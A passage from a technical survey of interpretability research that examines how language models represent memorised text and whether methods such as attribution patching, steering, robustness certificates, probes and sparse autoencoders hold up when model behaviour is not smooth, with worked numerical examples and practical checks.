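Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that the directions used for memorisation differ between examples. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has a loss curvature of 100 in a direction of its own, and all have a curvature of 1 in a shared direction. The average curvature is then only 0.1 in each private direction but 1 in the shared one. The directions used for memorisation should therefore look flat in an average over many texts.

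Researchers ranked directions in OLMo-2 7B by average curvature and compared memorised and unmemorised passages. At the input to one MLP block, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly on average than other text did, while other text activated the top 10% of directions 26% more strongly. The representations of the two kinds of text therefore differ, but average differences of this size don't require a gap between them, because two sets of points can overlap heavily and still have different averages.

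Merullo and colleagues then removed the low-curvature parts of the MLP weights in three layers. The model's exact recall of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and its recall of memorised historical quotations fell to 16.1%. Scores fell to 66–74% of their original values on arithmetic-heavy tests and to 74–86% on questions that required facts from memory, but stayed at 95–106% on logical reasoning. The model therefore also uses the removed components for facts and arithmetic. An edit based on an ordinary decomposition of the weight matrices reduced recall by about the same amount, so curvature was not essential for finding these components.

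### Clusters, dimension and probes

One observational result resembles Mabrok's clusters more closely. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that sentences cluster in embedding space according to how much of them a model has memorised, and that the distances grow with model size. Sentences with similar memorisation scores lie close together, which suggests a gradual change from unmemorised to memorised text as much as separate clusters. The growth with model size is also hard to interpret, because larger models usually have vectors with more entries, which alone can increase distances.

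Low dimension is similarly hard to interpret. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that models more readily memorise sequences with a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that their representations vary in few directions. The effect is strongest for sequences that appear rarely in training. However, the measure describes the sequence itself rather than the space around it. Simple or repetitive text might have a low dimension before any model memorises it, and might be easier to memorise for that reason.

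Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model has memorised a text. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the probe's output ranged from 0 for unmemorised text to 100 for memorised text. Placing five memorised speeches before an unmemorised passage raised the passage's score to 52 at layer 9 and 25 at layer 15. The probe may therefore detect something about the context, such as the presence of famous speeches, as well as memorisation of the passage.

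### Recall without a single trigger

In a simple version of the isolation theory, the prefix produces a single vector that contains the whole continuation. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a controlled experiment to look for such a vector. They continued training Pythia models from a saved checkpoint, with one copy trained on only the original data and the other on almost the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The passages came from internet text published after the Pile was collected.

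The researchers gave the second copy the beginning of a memorised passage. They replaced the vector at one prefix token in one layer with a vector from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next memorised token changed. Some tokens in the continuation didn't depend on any single prefix vector, and the share of tokens that depended on one fell as the continuation went on. Many tokens instead depended on grammatical structure. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one. The model seems to memorise some tokens and predict the rest as it would in any other text.

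Replacing one vector at a time can miss information that the model holds in two places, because the other copy is still available. A second experiment therefore matters more, in which Huang and colleagues took vectors from a model that had memorised a passage and inserted them into one that had never seen it. With vectors from the last layer, that model produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. The success rate for four tokens in a row was close to zero, whichever layer the vectors came from.

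This is evidence against a single vector that stores the whole passage. It doesn't rule out an isolated cluster, because a model might need its own trained weights at each step to continue from such a vector, and the receiving model had never learned those weights.

The experiment also tested whether the layers do anything unusual during recall. In most layers, more than half of the insertions that produced the next memorised token still produced it when the receiving model's own attention or MLP block did that layer's computation. The share was about 30% for a few blocks in early layers, which probably hold more information specific to the passages. About a quarter of the memorised tokens needed no insertion, because the model that had never seen the passages already predicted them correctly.

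Huang and colleagues also inserted shuffled versions of the passages. Five of the six checkpoints they tested memorised longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. The opposite would be expected if unusual combinations of tokens made text easier to store separately.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) identifies an early attention head in GPT-Neo 125M that attends strongly to rare tokens. The paper suggests that the model may use a paragraph's rare words to recognise it and recall the rest. If so, replacing an unusual name would disrupt recall more than replacing "the".

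### Memorised facts in a shared geometry

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of storing arbitrary facts. In an associative memory, each item has a vector roughly perpendicular to all the others, and a separate matrix records which items go together. The vectors alone contain no information about how the items are related. In a geometric memory, the positions of the vectors reflect these relations, including relations between items that never appeared together.

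In one study, transformers memorised the connections in a large star-shaped network, with many long paths leading out from a central point. The models also practised giving the full path to some of the endpoints, and were then tested on endpoints whose full paths they had never seen. The first step away from the centre is the hardest, because a lookup table would have to follow the chain all the way back from the endpoint to find the right path. The models succeeded even on very large networks.

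Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this with geometric memory, in which vectors for points on the same path are arranged so that the model can find the way without following every connection. They found this geometry even in models trained only on individual connections. Memorising arbitrary facts therefore doesn't have to push their representations apart.

These experiments used pairs of symbols rather than passages of text, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited to symbolic tasks. A model might arrange facts geometrically but store long quotations another way.

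### The space between training examples

The geometry can also break down when training continues long enough. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with 250 tokens in five groups of 50. A token from group M always came before one from group N, and one from group P always came before one from group Q.

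At many points during training, they averaged the embeddings of all the M tokens, did the same for the P tokens, and drew a line between the two averages. They put 200 vectors from this line into sentences in place of real tokens, and recorded how much probability the model gave to N tokens and to Q tokens as the next token.

Within a few hundred training steps, vectors near the average M vector predicted N and vectors near the average P vector predicted Q, with a smooth change between them. In a model with eight-entry embeddings, this pattern lasted until training ended at 5,000 steps. In a model with 128-entry embeddings, it had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared. By then even the average M vector gave little probability to N, although real M tokens still mostly predicted N. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning first organises the whole space and later affects only small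 regions around individual training examples.

This is the closest experimental match to the idea that memorised points are isolated in otherwise empty space. But the average of the embeddings may have become a poor test point. If 50 embeddings of length 1 are all perpendicular, their average has a length of only 0.14 and lies 0.99 from each of them. Fifty perpendicular vectors can fit in a space with 128 dimensions but not in one with eight. Testing points close to individual M tokens would show how far the meaningful region around each one extends.

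The training was also extreme, making 4,000 passes through the data (500,000 steps, each using 64 of the 8,000 training sequences). The researchers used neither weight decay nor dropout, two common ways to discourage memorisation. The order of events is the reverse of that in grokking, where models start to perform well on unseen examples only late in training.

A second experiment measured memorisation by the probability the model assigned to six-token strings. The grammar allowed two million equally likely strings, so a model that had learned only the grammar would need $\log_2(2{,}000{,}000)=20.93$ bits to encode each one. One million of these strings were in the training set. A model that memorised exactly which ones could save at most one bit per training string on average, which corresponds to doubling the string's probability.

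Early in training, the number of bits for seen and unseen strings fell together towards 20.93 in all three models. Later, the largest model gave seen strings a higher probability than unseen ones in almost every comparison, and its predictions for unseen strings became much worse. The middle-sized model gave seen strings the higher probability in about 88% of comparisons, and the smallest did so in only slightly more than half. Larger models therefore memorised more and, in doing so, followed the general pattern less closely, but probabilities alone can't show whether the memorised strings formed separate clusters.

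### Changing the prefix

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that small changes to a prompt make performance fall abruptly on memorised text and gradually on other text. It gives random bit flips at a rate of 2% as an example of a small change. Its illustration compares how GPT-4o completes a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

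If each character has eight bits and each bit flips independently, a 2% flip rate changes about 15% of characters and damages more than half of five-letter words. The memorised poem probably also starts with a higher score than the news report, so its score can drop further. The poem also differs from the news report in ways that could affect the result even without memorisation.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* finds a more gradual effect. The model's average loss was 1.26 on memorised passages rewritten with synonyms and 1.7 on unmemorised passages altered in the same way. If the losses are in nats, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 28% in the memorised passages and 18% in the others. Some of the advantage therefore remained after a substantial rewrite, although the memorised passages may also have been easier to predict.

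Different prefixes can also lead to the same memorised continuation. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M after applying three methods meant to make it forget particular passages. They made about 1,000 variations of each prompt by moving its boundaries or replacing a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, the share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22% with the original prompts to 56% with the variations.

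This result implies that more than one prefix can trigger the passage. However, it counts only the best of about 1,000 attempts, so it doesn't show how often a typical edit preserves recall. The forgetting methods had also targeted the original prompts, which made those prompts unusually ineffective.

All these edits change whole characters or words, so none of them can reveal a true jump. Testing for a jump would require blending the embeddings of two words in ever smaller steps, as with word senses, and recording the probability of each memorised token at every step.

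### The same text in two models

Distances between the vectors of memorised and unmemorised text are hard to interpret, mainly because memorised text is often unusual. A software licence has a different vocabulary and structure from a news article, so its vectors would probably lie apart from the article's even in a model that had never seen the licence. The same is true of code and scripture. Comparing memorised with unmemorised text in one model therefore can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of content.

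A better comparison gives the same passage to two models, only one of which was trained on it. Comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 partly does this, but the rest of their training data also differs. Huang and colleagues trained much more closely matched pairs from a common checkpoint, but used them to trace recall rather than to measure isolation. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs at a larger scale. Its eight main models have one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted text. Additional one-billion-parameter models were trained on the inserted text only during particular parts of training.

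With such a pair, researchers could measure the distance from each inserted passage to its nearest neighbours among ordinary texts, and divide that distance by the typical distance between ordinary texts in the same model. If this ratio were 1.5 in the model that memorised the passages and 1.4 in the model that never saw them, the passages would be unusually far from other text in both models, but memorisation would account for only 0.1 of the ratio.

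The comparison should also include passages that the first model was trained on but did not memorise, because training on a passage might move its vector even if the model can't reproduce it. Measuring every layer would show whether any separation appears only near the output, where a confident prediction of the next token could move the vector by itself. Giving both models prefixes with the same small edits would show whether memorisation makes the vector change more steeply.

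## Consequences for methods that assume smoothness

Methods that rely on smoothness can fail even on a continuous model, because most of them assume more than continuity. The table lists each method's main assumption and the finding that casts the most doubt on it.

| Method | Main assumption | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution | The slope stays about the same over the whole change | Attention heads with nearly all their weight on one token |
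| Steering | Effects grow steadily along a straight direction | Activation plateaus and curved sets of representations |
| Robustness certificates | The slope has a known, small limit | Rare steep places, and jumps between experts |
| Linear probes | One straight direction works for all the data | Curved sets of representations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions | Continuous quantities with no natural divisions |
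| Methods based on neighbourhoods | Representations lie on a smooth manifold | Irregular tokens |

### Gradients in a saturated head

Patching in a component's activation from another prompt shows how much that component matters, but each component needs a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

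Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, then multiplies each gradient by the difference in that activation between the two prompts. The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other.

Attention weights don't change at a constant rate as the scores change. In the head with two tokens, the slope of the first token's weight $w$ with respect to the score gap is $w(1-w)$. At a gap of 10, the head is saturated, meaning that nearly all its weight is on one token, and the slope is only 0.000045. Suppose patching a query moves the gap from 10 to $-10$. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change in the gap, so it predicts that the weight will fall by 0.0009. The weight actually falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005,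 which is about 1,100 times as much, and a researcher relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the query doesn't matter.

Starting from a tie produces the opposite error, an overestimate. The slope there is 0.25, so if a patch raises the gap from 0 to 10, the predicted increase is 2.5, but the true increase is 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a matching one about Beijing. Many of the queries and keys that attribution patching missed had a large effect on the attention weights when patched. The researchers' corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the new query or key, then multiplies the exact change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the example above, it would use a change of nearly $-1$ instead of $-0.0009$. Doing this for every query and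 key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation between positive and negative effects. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1 and its effect through later layers is $-0.9$, which gives a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. AtP\* repeats the gradient calculation with a different layer blocked each time and averages the absolute values of the results, so the two effects are less likely to cancel.

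### Corrections beyond the softmax

After the softmax, AtP\* still treats the rest of the model as linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error arises in these later computations. If $M$ is the output score and a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of attribution patching is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Zhang and Wang compute the first term with one additional backward pass and add it to the estimate. They can also split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one.

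The tests covered several tasks. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
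| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for an approximation based on one point. On factual questions, even five steps reduced the error by less than a tenth in the two largest models.

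The saturated head shows why extra steps can help. One correction at a gap of 10 raises the predicted fall in the attention weight from 0.0009 to 0.01, which is still about 100 times too small. Dividing the path into five steps raises the predicted fall to 0.86, because two of the steps start near the tie, where the slope is large.

Zhang and Wang call AtP\* incomplete because it corrects only the nonlinearity nearest the patched component. But they left AtP\* out of their comparison, so their results don't show which method is more accurate for saturated heads.

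*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses another way that attention can make gradients misleading. Suppose a head gives 50% of its weight to each of two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's attention score moves weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is close to zero. This gradient is accurate for a change to one score, but lowering both scores would change the output. The paper's method, GIM, flattens the attention weights when it computes the gradient, to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

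GIM did better than earlier methods on a benchmark for finding groups of components that carry out a task. But Zhang and Wang found it less accurate for individual components than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The results are compatible because GIM estimates the joint effects of components, while their test measured the effect of each component separately.

None of these gradient corrections would detect a true jump. Suppose a router switches from an expert that always outputs 2 to one that always outputs 0. The slope is zero on both sides of the switch, so adding up slopes over any number of steps predicts no change. Recomputing the router's selection, as AtP\* recomputes the softmax, would reveal the change of $-2$. None of these studies tested a model that selects experts.

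### Steering past a threshold

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$. The effect may be nearly absent at low strengths and then appear suddenly. For example, suppose the probability of a polite reply is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{6-\alpha}} .$$

This probability rises from 0.2% to 4.7% when the strength is raised from 0 to 3, and from 27% to 73% when the strength is raised from 5 to 7. Someone who tested only a strength of 3 might conclude that the vector has no effect.

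Activation plateaus could produce such thresholds. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) cite the GPT-2 plateau experiments as evidence that weak steering can have negligible effects, and add that strong steering can make the output degenerate. But those experiments didn't measure behaviours such as politeness, so the idea that plateaus explain thresholds in practical steering is an inference.

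The threshold can also differ between prompts. If a second prompt has its midpoint at 3 instead of 6, a strength of 4 gives a polite reply 73% of the time on that prompt and 12% of the time on the first. Averaging over many such prompts can produce a gradual curve even if each prompt has a sharp threshold.

### Steering along a curve

A straight steering direction can fail even when nothing changes abruptly. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from normal distributions. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution it had seen. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the model's internal vectors formed a smooth but strongly curved line.

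Researchers tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. A standard steering method subtracts the average vector for 300 from the average vector for 700 and adds half the difference to the model's vectors. This could move the mean to 500, but it also made the predictions much more spread out. When the researchers moved the vectors along the curve instead, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

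This shows that straight steering can change a property the researcher meant to leave alone, but not that the steered vectors were unlike anything the model normally produces. They left the curve for distributions with a standard deviation of 100, but the model also represents wider distributions. Its predictions widen without steering when the mean of the numbers in a list suddenly changes from 300 to 700. The predicted mean adjusts quickly, while the spread takes about 300 tokens to recover.

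Steering along a curve also requires knowing where the curve is. Sarfati and colleagues could find it because they controlled the mean, but most properties of ordinary text have no obvious scale. They acknowledge that their results are limited to numbers. Another version of their method, which used a family of linear probes to follow the curve, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

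### Certificates based on the worst case

A robustness certificate guarantees that no input change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. If the top token's score leads by $m$, and this lead can change by at most $L$ times the size of the input change, then no change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the top token.

The guarantee is only useful if $L$ is reasonably small. With a lead of 5 and $L=2^{24}$, the size of the layer-by-layer product for GPT-2 Small, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0000003. The neighbours of "$" in GPT-2's embedding table are around 4 away, so the guarantee wouldn't cover replacing even one token.

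Worst-case bounds are loose on typical text because they apply the maximum slope everywhere. For example, if a head has a sharpness of 10 and a score gap of 1, its leading token keeps most of the weight until the gap has fallen by 1. But a certificate based on the head's maximum slope of 2.5 only covers a fall of 0.2.

A certificate is valid only if its limit on the slope holds throughout the region it covers, so the slope at the current input cannot replace the worst-case slope. At a gap of 1, for example, the slope is only 0.00045, and using it would wrongly imply that the gap could safely change by 1,100. In a mixture-of-experts model, the slope has no finite limit in a region that contains a jump.

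For changes of wording, researchers can often avoid the problem by running the model on every edit in a fixed list, such as all the synonyms of one word. This gives an exact result for those edits without requiring a bound on the slope.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can still work when activation space has a boundary between two regions. If two categories lie entirely on opposite sides, a sharp boundary makes them easier to separate. But a probe trained in one region may fail in another, where a different direction may represent the same property.

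Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe can fail to generalise along a smooth curve. Their probes identified the mean of the number distribution with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on pairs of larger means. The direction of the best probe changed gradually with the mean, so the failure came from curvature and didn't require a boundary.

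Sparse autoencoders can also work when activations form separate regions, because different features can be active in each. Boundaries matter more when researchers replace an activation with the autoencoder's approximation, because the output may change a lot if a small error pushes a later layer's activation across a steep boundary. Inside a stable region, a larger error may have little effect, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the approximation is accurate.

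An autoencoder can also create apparent boundaries. Some designs use a function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until a feature's strength reaches a threshold and then outputs the full strength. With a threshold of 0.5, the recorded value jumps from 0 to 0.5 even if the model's activation changes smoothly. Researchers should check the original activation before attributing a jump in a feature to the model.

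### A smooth representation and a sharp decision

The strongest evidence for smooth structure comes from cases where researchers know what the model needs to represent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

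Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten features from a method related to the sparse autoencoder divided the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one feature was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Together, these discrete-looking features describe a continuous quantity.

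The model finds the end of the line by comparing the current character count with the width of earlier lines. Attention heads called boundary heads rotate the curve for one quantity relative to the curve for the other, so a count slightly below the line width gives a high attention score and the head attends to the previous line break. An attention switch can therefore come from a smooth representation. One of these heads can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain.

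The model then has to check whether the next word fits. It represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, a simple version of this rule ranked a randomly chosen line end above a randomly chosen position within a line 91% of the time.

A formula can show how the decision becomes sharp. Let $r$ be the remaining space and $j$ the length of the next word, and suppose the probability of a line break is

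$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(j-r-1/2)}} .$$

The probability is 12% if the word exactly fits and 88% if it is one character too long. The extra character moves the representation only a short distance along a smooth curve, but far enough to cross the plane.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the average vector for the current count with the average for another count, they changed whether the model predicted a line break. This worked even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve.

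The curve describes averages, though, and individual vectors vary around it. Probes that estimated the count from a single vector were typically off by about five characters. The study therefore doesn't rule out irregularities among individual vectors, or in parts of activation space unrelated to line length.

### Why months form a circle

Smooth structure can also come from patterns in language. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends mainly on the time between them. By this measure, January is about as closely related to February as June is to July.

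Each row of a table of these relationships has the same pattern, shifted by one month, so the table's basic components are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models learn these components from the table, so each coordinate of a month's vector follows a wave through the year. The slowest pair of waves places the months around a circle, and faster waves add ripples to the circle.

If the relationship between months weakens exponentially with time, the size of the waves that repeat $n$ times a year is proportional to

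$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the relationship weakens. For $\sigma=1$, the waves that repeat twice a year are about half as large as the yearly ones, and those that repeat three times are about a third as large. Similar calculations predict a rippled curve for historical years, and Karkada and colleagues also explain why simple probes can recover the coordinates of places.

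The circle of months still appeared in embeddings of moderate dimension after the researchers removed from the training text every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the time of year, and their connections to individual months preserve the pattern.

The proof covers simple word-embedding models. For large language models, the evidence is that their representations closely match the predicted shapes. The months can also lie on a smooth curve while tokens elsewhere are irregular. The result also does not determine how abruptly the vector for "May" would change between its uses as a month and as a verb.

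Even the predicted curve is smooth only if it has a limited number of waves. With unlimited waves and arbitrarily short time intervals, the exponential formula makes the distance between nearby points proportional to the square root of the time between them, so the curve would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Embeddings with a limited number of dimensions avoid this because they keep only the largest waves.

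### How much smoothness is enough

Many methods need smoothness only within a limited region. Zhang and Wang's correction, for example, assumes smooth second derivatives only on the straight line between an original activation and its replacement. They estimated how quickly these derivatives change by checking three points on each line. The resulting error limit held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It is a useful approximation but not a guarantee, because three points can miss a stretch where the derivatives change quickly.

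*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a method that doesn't assume the whole space is a smooth manifold. The method chooses practice problems for a language model during reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards. It uses the model's own vectors to divide the problems into groups and subgroups, and stops dividing a group if it is connected and has a low estimated dimension. An irregular point would mainly affect its own group.

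The method can also stop because it finds no further clusters or because the clusters would be too small, so a final group may still be irregular. The test doesn't check whether practising one problem improves the model's performance on its neighbours, and smoothness of the vectors alone doesn't establish that.

A method that relies on local smoothness needs evidence that the gradient stays accurate for changes as large as the intervention. A saturated attention head is smooth, and its gradient is accurate for very small changes, but the gradient fails to predict the effect of a full patch, which is a much larger change.

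### Practical checks

Researchers can test a range of steering strengths on each prompt, starting from zero, and record the probabilities of the relevant replies. They should use smaller steps where those probabilities change fastest. They should also measure properties they want to preserve, as Sarfati and colleagues did with the spread of the number distribution. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can record which experts are active to see whether a sudden change coincides with a switch between experts.

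Researchers doing attribution should check gradient estimates against full patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the components with the largest estimates, which removes false positives. To look for important components that the gradients missed, they patch random subsets of the rest and estimate how large any remaining effect could be. They also advise ordinary patching for whole layers, because gradients may be less reliable for components that large.

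Zhang and Wang suggest a warning sign that takes less compute. They divide the size of their second-derivative correction by the size of the original estimate, and flag a component if the ratio exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, although most of the flagged components had smaller errors. The saturated head with a gap of 10 would have a ratio of about 10, so it would be flagged. But the warning sign can't replace full patches, because it would miss a head that starts at an exact tie. The second derivative is zero there, so the ratio would be zero even if a large patch makes the gradient estimate five times too large.

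Fully patching a small sample of components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch components with large, medium and small gradient estimates, then add the median error to the estimates for the components they haven't patched. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch more of the components with the largest estimates. A median correction wouldn't repair a single badly underestimated head, so the method could still miss an important saturated head outside the sample.

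For methods that depend on neighbourhoods, researchers can estimate the dimension at several radii. McKenzie and colleagues use each point's two nearest neighbours, so their estimate describes only the smallest scale the data can show. On the character-count curve, for example, a small section looks one-dimensional, but a larger ball can contain several turns of the curve and give a higher estimate. If the estimate changes within the distance a method uses, researchers should divide the data into smaller regions or use a method that doesn't assume a fixed dimension. They should also repeat the test on artificial points from a smooth set with similar density, since uneven sampling alone can change the estimate.
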